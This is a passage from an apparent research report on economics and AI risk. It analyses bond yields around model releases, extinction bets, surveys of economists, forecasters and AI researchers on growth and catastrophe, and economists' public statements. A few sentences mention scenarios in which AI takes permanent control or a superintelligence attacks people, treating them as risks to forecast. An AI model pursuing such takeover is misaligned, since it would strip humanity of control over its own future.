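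AI seems to explain only part of the rise. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent increase in long-term yields to AI, mostly because it led investors to expect faster growth. The strategists gave more weight to inflation and government deficits (The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026)). Reuters' *Global bond selloff deepens, as U.S. 30-year yields hit highest since 2004* (2026) likewise attributed persistently high inflation to energy costs, government spending and a resilient economy. But Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) found that most of the rise in 10-year yields since February was in real yields, which higher expected inflation alone would not explain.

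AI companies can also raise interest rates by borrowing. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, August 2026) reported that real borrowing costs in major economies had reached their highest in over a decade as AI companies and governments sold more bonds. A company that borrows to build data centres expects good profits, but neither it nor its lenders need to expect 30 per cent growth or extinction.

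In an interview recorded on 31 March 2026, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin still took market prices as a sign that investors were sceptical of transformative AI. He put the 30-year real yield that morning at 2.75 per cent, the highest in 20 or 25 years but well within historical norms. He thinks yields can rule out growth of 30 per cent, and probably 10 per cent, arriving soon, but doubts that anyone could use them to tell whether investors expect growth of 5 per cent instead of 2 or 3.

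### What happens when a new model comes out

Because many things affect the level of interest rates, economists have also looked for sudden changes in rates when news about AI arrives. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, measured US government bond yields around major releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The paper's latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025.

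Yields fell around these dates, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points for some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check that this wasn't chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates and counted how often they produced a change as extreme. For the 15 trading days on either side of a release, the figure was about 4 per cent after adjusting for the many maturities tested. A second method that makes weaker assumptions about release dates gave 8 per cent. For 30 trading days on either side, the figures were 13 and 15 per cent, which most economists would not count as significant.

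They then split the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting website. After 17 releases, forecasters expected general AI sooner than before, and after the other 13 they expected it later. Yields fell clearly only around those 17. By Chow and colleagues' reasoning, news that AI is arriving sooner should have raised yields.

In the simplest model, lower yields mean that investors expect less growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or an abundance so great that money no longer matters. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because the formula for r multiplies growth by γ, which they set at 2.

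Over 30 releases, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by a total of 2.9 percentage points. It seems unlikely that investors thought the chance was that high to begin with, since the whole 10-year real yield was only 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022. A test by Andrews and Farboodi also counts against a change in the chance of extreme outcomes as the only explanation. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect their relative price. Around the releases, however, that relative price moved for longer maturities.

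In an October 2025 article, Andrews and Farboodi wrote that bond investors seemed unconvinced that AI would bring sustained or widespread growth. Their 2026 version is more cautious and lists several rival explanations for the fall in yields. AI may shift wealth from holders of safe bonds to owners of riskier assets, so that bondholders expect to be poorer even as the economy grows. It may enrich people who save most of what they gain. Or it may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, although the cost of insuring against a US default changed little around AI model releases. PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* attributes about half of the fall to a smaller term premium, the extra yield investors want for holding long-term bonds.

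Andrews and Farboodi find that AI releases move the prices of assets with no direct connection to AI, and conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Their results are much weaker evidence about what investors think transformative AI will do.

### Betting on the end of the world

Markets usually correct mispricing because better-informed traders can profit from it. A trader who expects human extinction has trouble profiting from that belief, since nobody could collect the winnings afterwards. There are two ways around this problem, but both have limits.

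One way to bet on human extinction is to borrow and spend. A person who borrows $100,000 for 30 years at a real rate of 3 per cent, with nothing to pay until the end, will owe $243,000 in today's money. If humanity dies out first, the person has enjoyed the $100,000 and never repays it. But few households can borrow on such terms, and anyone who did would face ruin if humanity survived. Even a person who thinks extinction is 50 per cent likely has good reason to keep saving in case it doesn't happen.

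The other way is to bet that long-term bonds will fall in price. If the yield on a 30-year inflation-linked bond with a single payment at maturity rises from 3 to 5 per cent, its price falls by 45 per cent, and an investor who has bet against it can spend the profit before the catastrophe. This works only if other investors become frightened well before then. If the yield first falls to 2 per cent, the bond gains 35 per cent, and a fund that bet against it would have to explain the loss to its clients, who may withdraw their money years before the fund is proved right.

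Many investors own long-term bonds for reasons other than their forecasts of the future. In September 2026 the US Treasury tried to buy back some of its long-dated debt and received too few offers. Kotok speculates that the holders had matched these bonds to payments they owe decades from now and did not want to sell them. A pension fund in that position will keep its bonds regardless of what its managers think about AI.

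A bet between Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky avoids the collection problem because Caplan paid in advance. Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that AI will destroy humanity. Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks it very likely will. Caplan announced the terms on the blog EconLog in January 2017. He gave Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky will pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

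The bet is equivalent to a 13-year loan to Yudkowsky at a real interest rate of 5.5 per cent, which he does not repay if humanity goes extinct by 2030. Like a bond yield, that rate reflects both the chance of extinction and ordinary reasons for preferring money now. If Yudkowsky discounts future money by 1 per cent a year for those ordinary reasons, the deal makes sense for him only if he puts the chance of extinction by 2030 above 43 per cent. At 6 per cent a year, the deal is attractive even if he expects no catastrophe.

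Such bets are also hard to make large. Caplan has to trust Yudkowsky to pay in 2030, which is easy for $200. A sceptic who offered $10 million would want the borrower to lock away enough money to repay it. That would leave the borrower with little extra to spend before the expected catastrophe, and so little reason to take the bet. Investors who bet against bonds face a similar problem, because brokers require them to set money aside against losses.

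### Saving in case AI goes badly

The formula for r leaves out uncertainty about growth, which makes people save more. If growth varies around its average in a bell curve with variance v, the formula becomes

r = ρ + γg + δ − ½γ²v

Suppose γ is 2, and AI raises expected growth from 2 to 3 per cent a year and the standard deviation of growth from 2 to 10 per cent. The higher growth adds 2 percentage points to the real interest rate and the extra uncertainty subtracts 1.9, so the rate hardly moves even though investors expect AI to change the economy a great deal.

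The effect is stronger when people fear for their own incomes. Suppose a worker has an 80 per cent chance of consuming three times as much in future and a 20 per cent chance of consuming only a quarter as much. The worker's consumption will average 2.45 times today's, but with γ at 2, a dollar saved for the future is still worth more than three times as much as a dollar today, because the worker might be poor when it arrives. Millions of people in this position would push interest rates down.

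Models of advanced AI can predict either higher or lower interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), households compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, and one-year interest rates could reach 10 to 16 per cent. In a 2026 model by Maresca, AI raises growth and lowers the interest rate on safe bonds. Andrews and Farboodi cite this second model as a possible explanation of their results.

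Growth might also fail to reduce the value of an extra dollar. If AI keeps inventing goods that people badly want, or if people care mainly about being richer than their neighbours, they will have as much reason to save as before. Chow and colleagues accept both exceptions but note that expecting extinction would raise interest rates in either case.

### Why booming shares are not reassuring

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Suppose a company would be worth $1 trillion without AI, and investors think there is an 80 per cent chance that AI triples its profits and a 20 per cent chance that AI kills everyone. If investors simply average the outcomes, they value the company at $2.4 trillion, more than double its value without AI, despite the risk of extinction. Shareholders are paying for profits they would receive only if they survive, so a high price is weak evidence about how likely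 survival is.

Good news about growth can even lower share prices, because it also raises the interest rate that investors use to discount future profits. With ρ at 1 per cent, γ at 2 and dividends growing as fast as consumption, a share is worth 50 times its yearly dividend if growth is 1 per cent, but about 17 times if growth is 5 per cent. Chow and colleagues give a correct example of this but state the condition for it backwards. They add that a government might seize the profits of a company that built transformative AI, and that the company might not be publicly traded.

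Investors' recent worries about AI have been mostly commercial. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) describes how investors first feared the technology would disappoint, then early in 2026 that it would work well enough to destroy software companies, and by September that AI shares were too expensive.

### How much danger a 3 per cent yield can hide

Bond yields can still rule out some beliefs. The next table shows the highest chance of extinction or extreme abundance that is consistent with a real yield of 2.95 per cent. The figures depend on what the real rate would be without AI, which nobody can observe. They also leave out precautionary saving caused by AI, and including it would raise them all.

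| Real rate without AI | Highest chance within 10 years | Highest chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 25% |
| 1% | 18% | 44% |
| 0% | 26% | 59% |

The 10-year yield is consistent with an even chance of extinction or abundance within a decade only if the real rate without AI would be about −4 per cent. That is implausibly low, so the investors who set bond prices almost certainly don't share the view, common in San Francisco, that AI is about to transform or destroy the world. Bond yields are much weaker evidence of what investors expect over 30 years. Real yields can fall below zero for reasons unconnected with AI, as the yield on Britain's 50-year bond has. If those reasons still apply, investors could be quite afraid of AI even when the yield is 3 per cent.

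Asset prices provide almost no information about the probabilities that matter most in the economic models. A 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe over the next hundred years, which is Ord's estimate, would add about 0.1 percentage points to yields. In November 2026 the ordinary 30-year yield fell by 0.185 percentage points in six trading days, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). A risk of the size Ord estimates could justify spending many billions of dollars on safety and still be too small to detect in bond yields.

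Prices also reflect investors' beliefs, and bond traders have no special knowledge of whether researchers can control a superintelligent machine. Yields don't distinguish hopes of growth from fears of extinction, whereas a survey can include separate questions about each.

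## What economists and forecasters believe

Researchers have mostly asked economists about AI's effect on growth, and AI specialists and professional forecasters about catastrophe. The Kent Clark Center has asked its panel of leading economists whether AI will substantially raise growth and unemployment over the next ten years. No one seems to have published a survey of a broad group of economists on how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

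### Growth forecasts

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and think tanks, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments). The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average. They first forecast US growth, then forecast it again assuming that AI would advance slowly, moderately or rapidly by 2030.

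In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. It can do years of research in months or even days, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual growth.

| Group | Expected growth, 2045–49 | Growth in the rapid scenario, 2025–29 | Growth in the rapid scenario, 2045–49 |
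|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The median economist expected growth of only 3.5 per cent a year two decades after 2030, even if machines can do most work by then. Growiec and Prettner assume 30 per cent. The economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and they expected ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips to hold growth back. They did expect large changes in employment and the distribution of wealth. In the rapid scenario, they expected 55 per cent of American adults to be working or looking for work by 2050, down from about 62 per cent now, and the richest tenth of households to own 80 per cent of the wealth.

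If these growth forecasts are right, the benefits to weigh against AI's dangers are much smaller than most models of this trade-off assume. In Jones's model with γ set to 2, permanently raising growth from 2.5 to 3.5 per cent would justify a one-time extinction risk of 1.2 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent for a rise from 2 to 10 per cent.

The forecasts are weak evidence of how likely economists think extinction is. Someone who sees a 9 per cent chance of extinction by 2050, and otherwise expects growth of around 2.5 per cent, would still give a median close to 2.5 per cent. Karger and colleagues also asked for a low forecast, with only a 10 per cent chance that growth would fall below it. For the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, the median economist's answer was 1 per cent. A typical economist therefore seems to put the chance of economic collapse from any cause, including extinction,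 at no more than 10 per cent. That limit is still well above the cutoffs in many of the economic models, and some participants may have ignored extinction because growth would then have no meaning. But *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, lists existential risk among the extreme outcomes that some economists mentioned when explaining their forecasts.

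The economists who took part may not represent their profession. Of the 4,866 experts of all kinds who were invited, 147 finished the survey. The participating economists were younger and less cited than those invited, and only two of the 69 came from the group of well-known economists that the researchers had approached. Weighting the answers by experience and region made little difference. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants stayed too close to past growth rates because the survey displayed historical data prominently next to the questions.

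### Forecasts of mass death

The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped to run that survey, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer new questions every few weeks. In May and June 2026 the institute asked them how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The table gives the median expert's answers from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

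| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent, and attributed about two-thirds of the danger to AI. The economists gave rapid progress a 14 per cent chance. If they are right, and moderate progress is as safe as slow progress, the overall chance of an AI catastrophe this century is about 3 per cent. Moderate progress is probably more dangerous than slow progress, which would make the overall chance higher.

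In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 60 of the 277 experts who answered were economists. The institute's summary of the risk forecasts doesn't separate their answers from those of computer scientists, company employees and policy researchers, so readers can't tell whether economists are more or less worried than the others.

A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would cause more than 800 million deaths but leave over 7 billion survivors, so forecasts of such a catastrophe overstate the risk of extinction. They can also leave out an existential catastrophe, because an AI might take permanent control without killing many people.

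Other surveys use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that experts saw a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 18 kinds of AI risk, if nobody acts to reduce them. In that study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, the global collapse of democracy or financial losses of $100 billion, and a single hurricane has caused losses that large. The 10 per cent in that study and the 10 per cent in the table therefore refer to very different dangers.

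The wording of a question can also mislead the people who report the answers. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute corrected a LEAP report after readers noticed a problem. The institute had asked panellists what share of their colleagues would eventually choose each scenario as the best description of AI progress, then reported the answers as probabilities. A panellist who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of colleagues to call it rapid, would have answered 20 per cent for the rapid scenario despite thinking it had no chance.

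### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute had tried earlier to find out whether argument could bring forecasters closer to agreement. It ran a tournament with 169 participants in 2022 and published the results in July 2023 in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The AI figures come from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI specialists. The table shows their median forecasts for 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

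| Group | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | AI causes extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.1% | 0.38% |
| AI specialists | 12% | 3% |

Participants spent months debating, and could win money for persuading others, but the two camps hardly changed their views. In a later project, the institute brought together people worried about AI and people sceptical of the risk. The median worried participant estimated a 32 per cent chance that more than 60 per cent of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic put it at 1 per cent.

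Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that could be checked within a few years, and nobody knows whether their skill carries over to events in 2100. The organisers could not wait until then to award prizes, so for distant questions they rewarded participants for predicting what other forecasters would say, which may have encouraged some to guess the consensus.

AI specialists in the tournament thought extinction was a quarter as likely as a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity. If that ratio still holds, LEAP's 10 per cent for the rapid scenario implies an extinction risk of about 2.5 per cent. This is above the 1.2 per cent that faster growth alone would justify in Jones's model. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that rapid progress could also add ten years to life expectancy.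 Raising life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 110 lifts the acceptable risk to 5.9 per cent. A planner who accepted the experts' forecasts would therefore accept the risk, but only because of the longer lives.

### What AI researchers say

The largest set of extinction estimates comes from AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Each respondent asked about extinction answered one of three versions of the question.

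| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. Depending on the version, between 41 and 51 per cent of researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Losing control is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so the third answer should not be higher than the first. It was twice as high, which suggests that many researchers don't have a precise probability in mind before they are asked.

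Despite worries about extinction, about 68 per cent of respondents thought that good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones. They disagreed on whether to slow down, with 35 per cent most optimistic about slower progress and 38 per cent about faster progress. But 70 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

Only 15 per cent of the people contacted took part. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague so that it would not attract mainly worried researchers, offered $50 for taking part, and found no sign of a large bias. Critics have doubts about the questions too. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to answer because so many of them started from the idea of existential risk. A team at University College London questioned over 4,000 researchers and concluded that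 most were not concerned about an existential threat, according to Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

Self-selected audiences can give much higher estimates than researchers do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of an event's audience at Harvard University, using a question adapted from the one to which researchers gave a median answer of 5 per cent. Before the event began, the median audience member chose the range from 40 to 60 per cent.

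The answer format affects estimates even more. In an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, people asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median answer of 5 per cent. Those asked for it in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of other rare events, answered about 1 in 15 million. Very small probabilities are awkward to write as percentages, and examples such as the odds of a lightning strike remind people how small a probability can be. Grace and colleagues accept that the same effect may influence AI researchers, though the researchers' training in numbers might reduce it.

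Statements by famous individuals are even harder to interpret, and none of those cited here is an economist. Growiec and Prettner list figures from 0 per cent for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to almost 100 for Yudkowsky, with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, at about 50. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) puts Hinton at 10 to 20 per cent. It also quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which might not mean extinction. Chivers' *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

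### "We Must Act Now"

The closest thing to a collective view from economists is "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement that Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and others published on 13 July 2026. Its first signatories included more than 200 economists, among them 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic (Lichtenberg 2026, *‘We are driving in the fog’*). Within days the total was nearly 2,000. Axios noted that the signatories came from both the left and the right, including Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen.

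The signatories wrote that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They expected opportunities such as large gains in living standards. The only risk they named was "large-scale job displacement". They did not mention extinction or loss of control, but this doesn't show that they dismiss those dangers, because the organisers kept the text short and vague to win broad support.

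In the pause letter, signatories asked about losing control of civilisation and demanded that laboratories stop training larger models. The economists asked for research into the economics of transformative AI, and for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer the technology towards helping people. They set no deadline and did not ask anyone to stop, so Cowen, who opposed the pause letter, could sign their statement without changing his mind about a pause.

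John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected even to the milder request. He thought policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and argued that people who tried to steer nuclear power had destroyed it.

Andrew McAfee, an MIT researcher who has worked with Brynjolfsson for 15 years, also refused to sign. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, McAfee agreed that AI would become far more powerful and would probably transform the economy, but doubted that this would happen by 2030. He complained that the signatories put risks before benefits, when economists generally believe that technological progress does more good than harm. He mainly objected to building new institutions before anyone knows what the problems are. He pointed to rising software job advertisements and low unemployment among young workers as signs that the damage might be small.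 He also cited the 2023 call for a pause as an intervention that might have been a mistake.

McAfee's own version asks economists and policymakers to build "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively". That is reasonable for unemployment, which governments can measure and compensate for. One reader replied that Congress had still done nothing about the harm social media does to children, more than a decade after it began. Nobody could respond after extinction, but McAfee was answering a statement about the economy and didn't discuss that risk.

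### Where individual economists stand

Six economists whose arguments recur in this report hold quite different opinions. They all chose to write about AI, so they aren't a representative sample of economists.

Charles Jones is the economist most willing to treat extinction like any other economic question. In January 2026 he still called for far more spending on AI safety, without claiming to know how likely a catastrophe is.

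Korinek emphasises how little anybody knows. In July 2026 he said that "we are driving in the fog" and that it was extraordinarily difficult to anticipate what would happen next. He has written mainly about how to share the gains from AI.

Joshua Gans doubts that a superintelligence would attack people in self-defence, but he still thinks it is vital to take the risk seriously. After the 2025 conference where Chevalier commented on Jones's paper, Gans wrote that the only known way to reduce the danger was to slow AI down dramatically, which he did not expect to happen. Robin Hanson wrote in 2023 that a takeover was unlikely and that he preferred to wait until the problems were better understood.

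Daron Acemoglu has been the most dismissive of extinction risk but among the most worried about nearly every other risk from AI. By July 2026, recent advances had made him more worried about near-term disruption, according to Lichtenberg. When he signed "We Must Act Now", he described the pursuit of artificial general intelligence as "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work".

In November 2025, Cowen was still unimpressed by the case for doom. His signature in July 2026 shows that someone can take seriously the idea of an economic transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution and yet doubt that AI will kill everyone.

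### Why they disagree

Economists' growth forecasts seem to differ more because of disagreement about what AI will do to the economy than about how quickly it will improve. Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in economists' forecasts for 2030 by source. Disagreement about how capable AI would be accounted for 0.3 per cent, while disagreement about its economic effects at a given level of capability accounted for 16 per cent. Nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. Part of the 16 per cent may still reflect disagreement about AI's capabilities, because two people who chose the same scenario could have imagined different systems, but the gap between the two figures is very large.

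Speed matters more for forecasts of catastrophe. LEAP's experts thought an AI catastrophe this century would be five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress, because governments and the public would have less time to adapt. Forecasters have sometimes greatly underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2023 the AI researchers expected it to take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of being able to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took less than three. By the LEAP experts' reasoning, anyone this surprised should probably raise their estimate of the danger too.

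Forecasters also disagree about which historical comparison to use. Economists who expect modest growth compare AI with electricity and computers, and no rich country has ever sustained growth above 10 per cent. Starting from humanity's long record of survival gives an initial estimate of extinction risk close to zero, while starting from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived gives a much higher one. More data cannot settle which comparison is right, which may be why months of debate changed so few minds.

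*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least worried. The survey can't show whether this is because reading about the subject makes people worry or because people who are already worried are more likely to read about it.

Finally, people differ in how much they trust institutions. Some of LEAP's forecasters expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, but others did not. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models that were already on the market. People who expect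 governments to act this quickly have a reason to worry less about extinction, but Cochrane and McAfee would see the same readiness to intervene as a danger in itself.
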